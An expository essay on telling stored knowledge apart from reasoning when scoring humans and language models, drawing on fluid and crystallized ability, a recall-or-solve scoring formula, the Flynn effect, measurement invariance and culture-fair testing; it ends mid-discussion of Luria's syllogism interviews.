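# Separating Accumulated Knowledge from Reasoning Ability When Measuring AI Capability

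## Why one test score cannot show where an answer came from

A person or an artificial intelligence (AI) system can reach a correct answer by drawing on stored knowledge or by reasoning. Stored knowledge is what the person or system has learned earlier. Reasoning means working out an answer that is not stored, by combining or building steps during the task. A test score is usually a count of correct answers, so a recalled answer adds as much to it as one that took an hour to work out.

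The difference matters when someone uses the score to make predictions. A high score that rests on extensive knowledge is good evidence of performance on familiar questions, but weaker evidence of performance on problems nobody has written down yet. Psychologists faced this problem with human tests decades before language models existed, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their terms and methods.

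### Fluid and crystallized ability

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided adult mental capacity into two kinds, fluid and crystallized ability. He described fluid ability as a general capacity to perceive relations between things, whether new or old, and said it grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field, which were built by fluid ability but no longer need fresh insight to work. In a 1941 letter quoted in *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016), he compared crystallized ability to dead coral, whose outline still marks the limits of the living process that made it. Cattell restated the theory in 1963, and psychologists now use the two terms, roughly, for solving unfamiliar problems and for using what one has learned.

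Much of the idea came from the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb. The letters that Brown examined show that Hebb had described two such components to Cattell, in conversation and in a conference talk, before Cattell drafted his own version. Hebb had reached the idea by testing patients after brain surgery. One of them, a man who had lost part of his right temporal lobe, scored well above average on language tests but below average on tests that used no language, one of which he failed completely. Hebb argued that a single combined score was useless for such a patient.

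Hebb's wording is in one respect more helpful than Cattell's, because his idea of knowledge covers much more than facts. He proposed that adult intelligence includes "a store of solutions" for common problems, and he included methods of approach and ways of seeing things in that store. He contrasted the capacity to develop new patterns of response with the functioning of patterns already developed.

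Two tests by the British psychologist J. C. Raven, both still in use, show the contrast in practice. Raven's Progressive Matrices are puzzles made of shapes. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) describes an easy item in this format. The test-taker sees a three-by-three grid with the bottom right cell empty and chooses the missing piece from eight candidates. Every row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, as well as one dark, one striped and one clear set of lines. The lines are vertical in the first row, horizontal in the second and slanted in the third. The third row already has its diamond and triangle, so the missing piece must be a square, and the other two rules make its lines dark and slanted. Some of the wrong candidates follow only some of the rules, and a person who has noticed only the rule for shapes may well pick one of them. Harder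 items have more rules, or rules that are harder to find.

The companion test is the Mill Hill Vocabulary Scale, a list of 88 words in order of increasing difficulty. An item of this type gives a word, such as "taciturn", and asks what it means. Someone who knows the word can answer at once, while someone who has never met it can do little except guess. Even so, *The Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Raven, 2000) puts the correlation between the two tests at about 0.5 among people of the same age, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

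### The general factor and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

That correlation is part of a wider pattern. In 1904, Charles Spearman, who later taught J. C. Raven, noted that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the average correlation across a wide range of human tests as about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists summarize such patterns with factor analysis, a family of methods that explain the correlations among many scores by a few unobserved dimensions. The largest dimension, called the general factor or *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in people's test performance.

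Cattell's student John Horn extended the theory to about eight broad abilities, adding short-term memory, processing speed and visual processing, among others, to the original two. John Carroll, working separately, reanalysed 460 sets of test data and in 1993 arranged the results in three layers, with *g* at the top, eight broad abilities in the middle and several dozen narrow ones at the bottom. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) hierarchy combines the two schemes. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, Kyllonen reviews the hierarchy and its critics, who object that it includes too many abilities on too little evidence. He still finds it a usable basis for deciding what to test in machines.

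Horn and Carroll agreed less than their joint name suggests. As McGrew (2023) recounts in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, a test author brokered the label in 1999 for practical reasons, and both men were soon unhappy with it. Horn regarded *g* as a statistical abstraction with no brain mechanism behind it. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, although he conceded that it could be a mathematical artifact. Their disagreement is a warning that a factor can summarize test scores well without corresponding to any single thing inside the person who took the tests.

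### How a language model acquires its answers

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that produces text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in text from a very large collection. After each attempt, a training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A model can get better at this task in very different ways, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a survey of research on the internal workings of models. Models memorize some passages word for word, and they store facts, such as a link between Michael Jordan and basketball. In some cases, a model that has long only memorized its training examples abruptly switches to a compact rule that also works on new examples.

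A model may answer one question by recalling a memorized passage and the next by applying a general rule, and the two answers can look equally fluent.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the developers' software rewards outputs that people judge to be good or that an automatic check finds correct. Developers also get models to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the final answer. The "reasoning" models now in wide use build on this. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* describes them as systems that generate and compare several outcomes before settling on one. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, capability improvements increasingly come from "post-training",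 the refinement that follows the initial training on data. Both pretraining and later training can contribute to knowledge and to reasoning. Pretraining can produce general rules, as the research on model internals shows, and a model that earns rewards on thousands of similar problems may learn a stock of methods for that type of problem.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each of the 10,042 items in the HellaSwag benchmark describes a situation and offers four continuations, from which the model must pick the most plausible. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems, and the model writes its own answers.

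### Stored answers, stored facts and stored procedures

Stored knowledge comes in three kinds. A stored answer is the solution to a question on the test. A model may have one because of contamination, which means that its training data included test questions or close copies of them. A stored fact is information that helps with many questions, such as the boiling point of water. A stored procedure is a learned method, such as long division or a proof technique, that applies to new cases.

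The third kind causes most of the trouble. Ilić and Gignac reproduce a GSM8K question that shows why: in a family of 180 children, the ratio of boys to girls is 5 to 7, and the boys share $3,900. How much does each boy get?

The answer is $52. A model that met this question in training could repeat the number from memory. Another model could apply the standard method for ratios: add 5 and 7 to get 12, divide 180 by 12 to get 15, multiply by 5 to get 75 boys, and divide 3,900 by 75. A child who has never had a lesson on ratios could also reach $52 by imagining the children in groups of twelve, each with five boys and seven girls, finding that there are fifteen groups, and counting five boys for each. Her arithmetic is the same as that of someone who followed the textbook, and their written chains of thought might be identical, even though she worked out the method during the task and the other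 person already knew it.

Classifying test items raises the same problem. Ilić and Gignac count GSM8K as a measure of fluid reasoning, but the CHC hierarchy, as they describe it, also includes the broad ability of quantitative knowledge, where long division belongs. Both placements are defensible because the right one depends on what the solver had already learned. The ratio question that is a real problem for the child is routine for an accountant. A language model is probably closer to the accountant, since its training text probably included many ratio problems, though it may still have to work out which methods to use and in what order.

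Changing the numbers in the question would prevent a model from relying on a stored answer, but the model could still use a stored procedure, since the same steps would work with the new numbers.

### The recall-or-solve formula

A little algebra shows how much a single score conceals. Suppose that a model recalls the answer to a test question with probability *k*. When it does not recall the answer, it tries to solve the question and succeeds with probability *r*. The share of questions it fails to recall is 1 − *k*, and it solves a fraction *r* of those, so its expected score is

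score = *k* + (1 − *k*)*r*.

Suppose two hypothetical models take a benchmark of 100 questions. Model A has *k* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.25, so it recalls 60 answers and solves 10 of the other 40 questions, for a score of 70. Model B has *k* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.625, so it recalls 20 answers and solves 50 of the other 80, which ties it with model A at 70. On new questions of the same difficulty, with no answers to recall, *k* is zero and the score equals *r*, so model A would score 25% and model B 62.5%.

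If each question offers four options, as in HellaSwag, blind guessing also gives 25%, so Model A might not be reasoning at all.

Other models besides these two fit. For a score of 70%, any *k* from 0 to 0.7 is possible, with *r* equal to (0.7 − *k*)/(1 − *k*). The score gives one equation with two unknowns, so more questions of the same type will make the 70% estimate more precise but will not narrow the range of possible *k*.

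The same problem arises when scores rise from one generation of models to the next. If the successor to model A scores 85%, at least three histories could have produced that result.

| Model | *k* | *r* | Score on the benchmark | Score with nothing to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 70% | 25% |
| Successor that recalls more | 0.80 | 0.25 | 85% | 25% |
| Successor that solves more | 0.60 | 0.625 | 85% | 62.5% |
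| Successor that does both | 0.70 | 0.50 | 85% | 50% |

All three successors gained 15 points on the benchmark. On new questions, the first gained nothing, the second gained 37.5 points and the third gained 25.

When *k* and *r* both rise, there is no unique way to divide the credit. In the last row, the increase in *k* alone would have added 7.5 points and the increase in *r* alone would have added 10. These sum to 17.5, which is 2.5 more than the actual gain because both figures count the questions that the successor now recalls and could now also have solved.

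A high *k* also makes a benchmark less sensitive to reasoning. When *k* is 0.6, a 10-point improvement in *r* raises the score by 4 points, and when *k* is 0.9, by only 1. A score may therefore jump without any improvement in reasoning, or stay flat near the top of an old benchmark while reasoning improves a lot.

The formula splits the three kinds of stored knowledge between its two terms. Stored answers belong to *k*. Stored facts and procedures mostly help with questions whose answers the model has not stored, so they raise *r*. Much of Model B's 62.5% on new questions may therefore come from methods it learned in training, and a test that removes every stored answer would still leave that knowledge in place.

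This assumes that *k* and *r* are separate quantities and that one can change while the other stays the same. Some of the human evidence supports this assumption. Hebb's patient kept his vocabulary but lost other abilities. Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018) also report in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence* that fluid and crystallized ability both grow during childhood, but from young adulthood fluid ability declines while crystallized ability holds steady or rises. They caution that most fluid tests have time limits and older people work more slowly, so part of the measured decline may be a loss of speed.

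Other findings make the assumption less certain. When psychologists group tests into broad abilities, fluid ability is almost indistinguishable from *g*. Yet *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) points out that vocabulary is consistently among the individual tests most closely tied to *g*, often more closely than abstract puzzles. It is odd that knowing what words mean, which seems to take so little effort, should predict performance on other tests so well. Cattell's explanation was that people invest fluid ability in learning, so a large vocabulary partly reflects good reasoning in the past. Sarraf and colleagues consider the direct evidence for this investment theory weak, and they cite a 2004 study by Ferrer and McArdle, perhaps the most thorough test of the theory, whose results went against it.

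The opposite influence, of knowledge on reasoning, would be a bigger problem for the formula. A child who learns long division can then solve problems she couldn't before, including some that no teacher has shown her. If language models benefit from stored knowledge in the same way, *k* and *r* will tend to rise together, and a model that recalls a lot may therefore also be good at solving problems whose answers it cannot recall.

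## Rising IQ scores: what grew when the scores grew

Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century in nearly every country with good records. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. They still disagree about its cause. People may have become better at reasoning, or they may have learned things that help with the tests, and the scores alone fit either explanation. Some of the tools psychologists used to explain the rise would also work for successive generations of AI models.

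An IQ score compares a person with a reference group. When publishers issue a test, they set the average of a large sample at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. When they revise the test, they set the average of a new sample at 100, which hides any change between the two samples. Flynn found the change by collecting studies in which the same people had taken both an old and a new version. If a group averages 100 against the new sample and 108 against the old one, the old sample must have performed about 8 points worse than the new one.

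In his 1984 paper, Flynn estimated that Americans gained nearly 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, about three points a decade. His 1987 paper covered 14 countries. Some had given military conscripts the same test questions for decades, which avoids the problem of changing versions. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982 on a test like Raven's matrices.

### The largest gains came on the most abstract tests

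The broadest analysis, *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015), combined 219 studies covering almost four million people in 31 countries from 1909 to 2013.

| Type of test | Typical task | Gain per year | Gain over a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Completing a matrix or number series | 0.41 points | 41 points |
| Spatial | Rotating an object in the mind | 0.30 points | 30 points |
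| Full-scale | Average of many subtests | 0.28 points | 28 points |
| Crystallized | Vocabulary, general knowledge | 0.21 points | 21 points |

The rates of gain varied widely around these averages. Fluid scores rose by 0.93 points a year between 1924 and 1935, by 0.20 between 1938 and 1952, and by 0.22 after 1985. Crystallized scores rose by about 0.30 points a year from the early 1960s to 1987, and by only 0.04 a year after that.

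Individual subtests show a sharper contrast. Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*, note that the smallest gains came on Arithmetic, Vocabulary and Information (a general-knowledge quiz). All three resemble schoolwork. Gains were much larger on Similarities, in which test-takers say what two things have in common. An average child of the early 2000s would have scored at the 94th percentile of her grandparents' generation on that subtest. Similarities usually counts as a verbal test, so its large gain may make the crystallized average overstate how much knowledge grew.

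Scores rose fastest on matrix tests, whose designers had tried to leave out the words, sums and facts that schools teach. Most people would have predicted faster gains on tests of that content, because children were spending more years in school.

### Flynn's paradox

A gain of three points a decade adds up to 30 points a century, so extrapolating back from modern norms puts the average person of 1900 at about 70. About 2% of people score below 70 today, and clinicians have long used that score as a rough threshold for intellectual disability. The faster rate of gain on fluid tests would put the 1900 average at 59.

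This is partly extrapolation, since Pietschnig and Voracek's data on fluid intelligence begin in 1924. But the psychologist Ulric Neisser got a similar result for 1932, a year in which Americans took a standardized test. He estimated that Americans of that year would have averaged 80 by 1997 norms, and that nearly a quarter of them would have appeared deficient.

It is hard to believe that half the adults of 1900, who ran farms, railways and households, were intellectually disabled, or that their great-grandchildren are a generation of exceptional minds. Flynn argued in 1987 that a real gain of this size should have produced a cultural renaissance too great to overlook, and he saw none. He concluded that the tests measured a kind of abstract problem-solving with little practical significance, a view he later abandoned. Pietschnig and Voracek mention that others have cited younger top chess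 players and growing numbers of patents and scientific articles as evidence of a real gain. This evidence is weak, because better chess training and more scientists would have had the same effects.

### When a higher score means more ability

The paradox depends on the assumption that a score of 100 meant the same thing in both generations. Psychologists call the condition that would justify it measurement invariance: two people with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. The usual way to check it starts from a simple model of each subtest:

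score = intercept + loading × ability + error.

Ability is a person's position on a factor that several subtests share. The loading is how many points one extra unit of ability adds to the subtest score. The intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero, which researchers usually set at the earlier cohort's average. Error covers luck and anything specific to that subtest.

A researcher fits this model to both cohorts and then tightens it in stages. The first version requires only that the same subtests depend on the same factors. The researcher then forces the loadings to be equal in the two cohorts, then the intercepts, and finally the amount of error. If a restriction makes the model fit the data much worse, that restriction was false. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, warn against a widespread belief that equal loadings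 are enough. Equal loadings mean that an extra unit of ability raises a subtest score by the same amount in both cohorts. One cohort could still score higher on some subtest for reasons unrelated to ability, and only a comparison of intercepts would reveal it.

In both scenarios of an invented example, the earlier cohort averages 50 on three subtests, and the later cohort averages 4.5 points higher across them.

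| Subtest | Loading | Earlier cohort | Later cohort, scenario A | Later cohort, scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 4 | 50 | 53 | 51 |
| Arithmetic | 6 | 50 | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| Matrices | 8 | 50 | 56 | 61 |

In scenario A, a rise of 0.75 units in ability fully explains the gains of 3 points in vocabulary (4 × 0.75), 4.5 in arithmetic and 6 in matrices.

No single rise in ability explains scenario B. The vocabulary and arithmetic gains both imply that ability rose by 0.25 units, which should have added 2 points to the matrices score, but that score rose by 11. The other 9 points must be attributed to a higher intercept for matrices, which means that a member of the later cohort would score 9 points higher on matrices than an equally able member of the earlier one.

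Scenario B could also mean that ability rose by 1.375 units, enough to explain all 11 points on matrices, while the other two subtests became harder, for example because some words fell out of use. The model can show that the subtest scores did not change together as they would if only a single ability had changed, but we need other evidence to decide which subtests themselves changed.

*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) applied this analysis to five test batteries on which scores had changed between cohorts in the Netherlands, Denmark or Estonia. Invariance failed in all five, which means that the abilities the designers meant to measure could not alone account for the changes. Those abilities may still have grown somewhat, as in scenario B, but nobody can tell how much from the total score.

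Increased guessing may explain why later test-takers score higher than earlier ones of equal ability (a difference in the intercept). Most matrix tests are multiple choice, so a person who guesses when stuck will outscore an equally able person who leaves a blank. Pietschnig and Voracek reviewed studies that tested this directly and found that more guessing contributed to the gains on both fluid and crystallized tests. Guessing cannot be the main cause of the gains, because substantial gains remained after researchers corrected for it, and scores were already rising before multiple-choice group tests became common.

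### A learned way of solving matrix puzzles

Fox and Mitchum propose a more interesting explanation than guessing. To solve a matrix puzzle, a person has to decide which part of one picture corresponds to which part of another, and this is easy when the corresponding parts look alike. Two of their puzzles, with letters in place of the original symbols, show the difference this makes.

In the easy one, KP is to ME as KP is to M_. The missing letter is E, and the solver only has to match identical letters. In the hard one, KMP is to PKM as TKT is to MM_. Matching letters fails here because T never appears in the first half and P never appears in the second. The solver has to notice that every letter in a half appears there exactly twice, so the missing letter is K. Pairs are a familiar idea, but nothing about the letter K suggests them. The solver must give up the first description of the parts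 and try a more abstract one.

Fox and Mitchum graded the rules in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a difficult 36-item version of the test, by how little the corresponding parts have in common. At level 1, the parts look alike and occupy the same position in their rows or columns. At level 2, they share either appearance or position. At level 3, they share neither, and only their role in the rule connects them. Earlier research had shown that items become harder as the parts become less alike and as the number of rules increases. Fox and Mitchum predicted that later generations would have gained mainly on items with dissimilar parts, and that the number of rules would not affect the gain.

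Their first study compared two cohorts' pass rates on each item. The earlier cohort was 2,256 young people in Britain, born around 1940 and tested around 1961. The later one combined five samples, totaling 1,611 students born around 1990, from the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and South Africa. The two cohorts had nearly the same overall pass rate, 60% and 63%, but they did well on different items. As predicted, the later cohort's advantage grew with the dissimilarity of an item's parts (a correlation of 0.60 with the number of rules held constant) but not with the number of rules (a correlation of −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero).

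The nearly equal total scores make the comparison cleaner but also a little suspect, because given the Flynn effect, an ordinary sample from 1961 should have scored well below modern students. The 1961 sample consisted of air force recruits, applicants for telephone engineering jobs and trainee teachers. At least two thirds were men, whereas most of the later cohort were women. Fox and Mitchum concede that something peculiar to the early sample could have distorted the result. However, each of the five later samples shows the same pattern on its own.

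Pass rates do not show which people passed which items, so the second study used individual answers. Fox and Mitchum analysed the responses of 151 students, whose average age was 19, and 72 older people, whose average age was 73 and who belonged to roughly the same generation as the 1961 sample. The students solved an average of 17.1 of the 32 items, and the older people solved 10.8.

This study tested measurement invariance for individual items. If it holds, then among people with the same total score, a person's answer to a particular item does not help predict their generation. Fox and Mitchum looked at wrong answers as well as right ones because a wrong option that fits two of three rules earns no more credit than a blind guess.

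Five of the 32 items failed the check when answers were marked right or wrong, and 18 failed when Fox and Mitchum graded each answer by the number of rules it satisfied. Overall, older people had found more rules than students with the same total score, as the theory predicted, although 7 of the 18 items showed the opposite. The theory also predicted that the older group would reach lower levels of dissimilarity than students with the same total, but no such difference appeared once the analysis allowed for the number of rules. Fox and Mitchum attribute this to the test, because few of its wrong options distinguish between the levels. They may be right, but in that case the evidence on dissimilarity comes almost entirely from the first study.

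Age is the other difficulty, since more than fifty years separate the two groups. Fox and Mitchum answer that ageing cannot explain the results of their first study, because both cohorts were about 20 when tested.

The jump from 5 items to 18 suggests that scores can behave alike in two groups, and so pass an invariance check, even when the groups solve the items in different ways. The test looked almost invariant when answers were marked only right or wrong, although the two generations seem to have lost points for different reasons.

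If Fox and Mitchum are right, much of the gain on matrices came from the spread of a stored procedure for finding a more abstract match when the obvious one fails. By their reading, this procedure is also what separates two computer programs that Carpenter and colleagues wrote to solve Raven's items. The stronger program has extra procedures that try other matches when parts with the same name do not yield a rule. The same habit would help on Similarities. A child asked what dusk and dawn have in common may think first of the time of day or the half-lit sky, but she will score better if she keeps looking until she sees that both separate night from day.

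The procedure works on puzzles that the solver has never seen. If more people learned it, their scores would rise even on a test made entirely of new puzzles, and the rise would look like an improvement in reasoning.

### Schooling, nutrition and feedback

In his 2007 book *What Is Intelligence?*, Flynn argued that modern life had taught people to see the world through "scientific spectacles", sorting things into abstract classes and reasoning about hypothetical cases. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a modern child says that both are mammals. A child in 1900 would more likely have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The psychologist Alexander Luria found a similar preference for practical links over categories among unschooled villagers he interviewed in Central Asia. The older answer shows good knowledge of dogs and rabbits but earns little or no credit on an IQ test. Flynn's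 idea is plausible but hard to test in this form. Fox and Mitchum's theory is a narrower version that makes predictions about particular test items.

Schooling is one obvious way to acquire the spectacles, and there is strong evidence that it raises IQ scores. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined nearly 30 studies with about 600,000 participants in total. Some of the studies followed people's scores over time. Others used reforms that lengthened compulsory schooling, or admission dates that gave one child a year more school than another of almost the same age. Each additional year raised scores by an estimated 1 to 5 points. If the effects added up, five more years of school would raise the average by 5 to 25 points.

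Pietschnig and Voracek conclude that education played a part in the gains but cannot account for the large rise in fluid scores. They report that infants' scores rose too, and that crystallized scores still rose substantially after researchers controlled for education. Their conclusion is probably too strong if schools also teach habits of abstract thinking. Adults also gained more than children on fluid and spatial tests, as one would expect if extra years of education raised scores.

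Better nutrition and health would raise scores by improving the brain itself. Over the same period, people in rich countries became taller and their heads became larger. In a Spanish comparison of children tested thirty years apart, the gains were concentrated in the lower half of the distribution, where poor nutrition was probably most common. However, Flynn found no trace of the 1944 famine in the scores of the Dutch conscripts tested in 1962, who had been in the womb or newly born at the time. A healthier brain should also make it easier to learn words and arithmetic, so nutrition alone does not explain why those subtests lagged. Lead is a smaller and more recent factor, with restrictions on it adding an estimated 4 to 5 IQ points in the United States since the 1970s.

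All these environmental explanations once faced the same objection. Studies of twins and families attribute much of the difference in IQ within a generation to genes, which seems to leave too little room for the environment to raise the average by 20 or 30 points. In 2001 Flynn and the economist William Dickens proposed that people who start with a small genetic advantage seek out more demanding schoolwork, friends and jobs, which increase the advantage. The studies then attribute the whole difference to genes, including the part that the environment supplied.

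The same feedback can operate across a society, because people also learn from those around them. Suppose every point added to the average IQ raises each person's score by a further 0.7 points. An initial rise of 3 points then adds 2.1, which adds 1.47, and so on, for a total of 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10 points. These invented numbers illustrate how modest causes could have produced a large rise. Feedback could amplify a test-taking habit as easily as a general capacity to reason, so we cannot infer from the multiplier what grew.

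Some researchers hold that the gains were not in *g*. Pietschnig and Voracek found smaller gains on tests more strongly connected to *g*, and *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* reports gains unrelated to *g* among older Europeans between 2005 and 2022. Pietschnig and Voracek's result depends heavily on how they ranked the tests. They assumed that crystallized tests have the strongest connection to *g* and fluid tests the weakest, so their finding largely restates the fact that vocabulary scores rose less than matrices scores. Psychologists who regard fluid ability as almost the same thing as *g* would reverse the ranking, and therefore the conclusion.

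Simply correlating subtests' gains with their loadings can mislead in the opposite direction. In scenario B, the subtests with loadings of 4, 6 and 8 gained 1, 1.5 and 11 points. The correlation of 0.89 looks like strong support for a rise in general ability, but 9 of the 11 points gained on matrices may have had another cause.

The general factor, *g*, may itself be changing. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold*, which compares cohorts from 2005 to 2024, suggests that correlations among tests have weakened. Because *g* summarizes those correlations, a gain in *g* between two such cohorts would be hard to define.

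### Falling scores

The rise has stopped or reversed in several countries, with scores falling in Denmark, Finland and Norway. In the United States, Dworak and colleagues (2023) analysed tests that about 394,000 adults had taken online between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on matrices, verbal reasoning, and letter and number series, but rose on mental rotation in the later years. The participants were volunteers, so changes in who found the website, or in how hard they tried, may explain some of these shifts.

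Norway has better data, because its armed forces tested nearly every young man. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) compared the scores of brothers born between 1962 and 1991. The rise, the turning point and the decline all appeared within families. If scores had fallen because less able parents were having more children, brothers born in different years would show no trend, since they have the same parents. TheScienceBreaker's *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*, a plain-language account of the study, adds that men with low scores were having fewer children than others. The cause must therefore lie in the environment, which includes diet, schools and the age of the test questions.

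In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) examined score changes within the Norwegian armed forces' test, which has had the same three parts since 1954: figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. Average scores rose until 1993, mostly because matrices scores rose, and later fell because word and mathematics scores fell. They could not attribute the rise or the fall to a change in underlying general ability. According to the blogger Cremieux, in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, every version of their model that forced the intercepts to be equal across cohorts fit the data unacceptably badly. Three subtests are a small number for estimating a general factor, so the evidence that the parts changed separately is stronger than the evidence that general ability did not change.

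A summary by the test company RiotIQ, also titled *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, covers scores from 1957 to 2008 in more detail. Performance on matrices stayed level after the peak, while mathematics scores fell below their 1957 level. RiotIQ says the researchers suspect that some of the test's words have become antiquated and that Norwegian schools now spend less time on calculation by hand and more on mathematical concepts. A conscript in 2008 may have scored below his grandfather in mathematics because he had rarely done long division on paper, a learned procedure that his grandfather had practised for years.

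## Tests meant to be free of culture

If a habit of looking for abstract matches can spread through a country in two generations and raise its scores on matrix puzzles, a similar difference in habits could explain a score gap between two countries tested in the same year. Psychologists have worked on this problem for about a century. Some removed words and facts from the test, some used materials that the test-takers already knew, and some taught the task before scoring it.

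### Removing words and facts

In 1917 the United States Army needed to test recruits who could not read English. Its psychologists wrote the Army Beta, in which examiners explained the tasks by gesture and recruits traced mazes, counted cubes in drawings and filled in the missing parts of pictures. The test required no reading, but the pictures included a tennis court without a net and a phonograph without a horn. A recruit who had never seen a phonograph could not work out that it needed a horn.

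Raymond Cattell removed the familiar objects as well. His 1949 test used abstract drawings. Test-takers had to continue a series, find the odd one out, complete a matrix or choose a design that met a given condition. Cattell first called it a "culture free" test and later, more modestly, a "culture fair" one.

Raven's matrices became the usual choice for comparisons between countries. If they measured reasoning alone, schooling should make little difference to the scores. Greenfield (1997), in *You Can't Take It With You*, cites a 1972 review of results from Africa and Madagascar, where scores rose with years of schooling and fell with time since leaving school. The fall looks like a skill fading without practice, though people who left school long ago also tend to be older, and fluid ability declines with age.

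Removing the words from a test can even make it harder for people from another culture, since interpreters translate verbal questions but not diagrams. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing* (Gonthier, 2022) describes a study in which Ugandan student nurses and technical students performed much like English students on verbal tests, but had great difficulty copying a printed design with coloured blocks.

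Gonthier starts from Carpenter and colleagues' account of how people solve matrix puzzles, divides the process into seven steps, and examines the assumptions behind each one.

| Step | What the solver needs to have learned |
|---|---|
| Look over the puzzle | To read a grid in rows, from left to right and top to bottom |
| Break each cell into parts | To see a figure as an assembly of separate shapes |
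| Note the features of each part | Convenient words for shapes, numbers and positions |
| Match parts in neighbouring cells | Which shapes count as the same kind of thing |
| Compare the matched parts | Which differences matter, such as a change of orientation |
| Find the rule | That a row of pictures can show one thing changing |
| Choose the answer | How to use a set of options, most of them wrong |

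Some of this learning is easy to overlook. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, describe positions by compass direction, so turning the test sheet changes their description of where a dot lies. People who read from right to left tend to scan pictures that way too, so some testers in Arabic-speaking countries have printed the puzzles in mirror image.

Gonthier concedes that existing research does not show how much any of these influences changes a score. Many of his examples come from remote communities, and most people who take the test today know what a triangle is. He argues that familiarity varies by degree, so weaker versions of the same effects could appear within a single country. This is plausible but so far mostly untested. Researchers could test it by tracking test-takers' eye movements or asking them to name the shapes.

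### Using materials people know

In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Serpell asked Zambian and English children to copy patterns in several materials. Many of the Zambian children made toys out of wire, while the English children had much more practice with pencil and paper. The Zambian children did better with wire, and the English children did better with pencil and paper. The two groups did about equally well with clay, which was about equally familiar to both.

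A tester who used only pencils would have concluded that the English children were better at reproducing patterns, and one who used only wire would have concluded the opposite. A general difference in ability cannot explain this reversal, because the abler group should have done better with both materials. But the study does not show how to choose a fair material. Clay seems fair partly because the groups scored equally with it, and a designer who chooses it for that reason assumes that the groups are equally able.

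In *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking*, Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971) changed the materials of a reasoning task but kept its logical structure. They worked with the Kpelle, a rice-farming people in Liberia. The first version used an electrical box from American research on children. One button released a marble and another released a ball bearing, but only one of the two objects released a prize when dropped into a hole. Participants learned each fact separately. The test was whether they would then go straight to the right button and use the object it released to get the prize.

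Only 15 to 30% did so, depending on the group, compared with about half of American third-graders in earlier studies. Many participants seemed afraid of the box or waited for instructions. Cole and colleagues then replaced the buttons with two matchboxes, each holding a key of a different colour, and the hole with a locked box that one of the keys opened. The share who solved the problem directly rose to 70 to 80%, and adults who could not read were at the top of that range.

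Stored knowledge may explain this result. Everyone already knew that keys open locks, which may have given them half of the solution to the second version. To check, Cole and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar parts in seven combinations and tested Kpelle schoolchildren and American first-graders. A familiar first stage made the problem easier for both groups, but a familiar lock and key at the end made little difference. The strange apparatus had apparently kept people from showing that they could combine two facts, both here and in the American studies.

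### White bears and black deer

Alexander Luria also gave logic problems to the villagers who preferred practical links over categories. He had travelled to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in the early 1930s to see whether thinking changed as schools and collective farms arrived. In *The Making of Mind*, he recalls that his team avoided standard tests, which the villagers would have found pointless. The interviewers began with long conversations in tea houses or around campfires and gradually introduced the problems, like riddles.

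In one problem, Luria's team told a 37-year-old villager that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. They then asked him what colour the bears there are. He answered that there are different sorts of bears. When pressed, he said that he had seen a black bear and no others, and that "we always speak only of what we see". He would not say more, but a young Uzbek who was listening pointed out that, from the interviewer's words, the bears must be white.

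This was a typical reply among people who could not read. They did a little better on problems about cotton, which they grew. When told that cotton needs hot, dry weather and that England is cold and damp, some eventually agreed that, going by the interviewer's words, cotton could not grow there. Educated participants answered both kinds of problem immediately.

Perhaps the villagers could not reason from premises outside their experience. Luria first asked people to repeat the problem, and their answers are the best evidence for this reading, because people cannot combine premises they have not kept in mind. After hearing that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal, one person repeated only two separate questions, whether precious metals rust and whether gold rusts.

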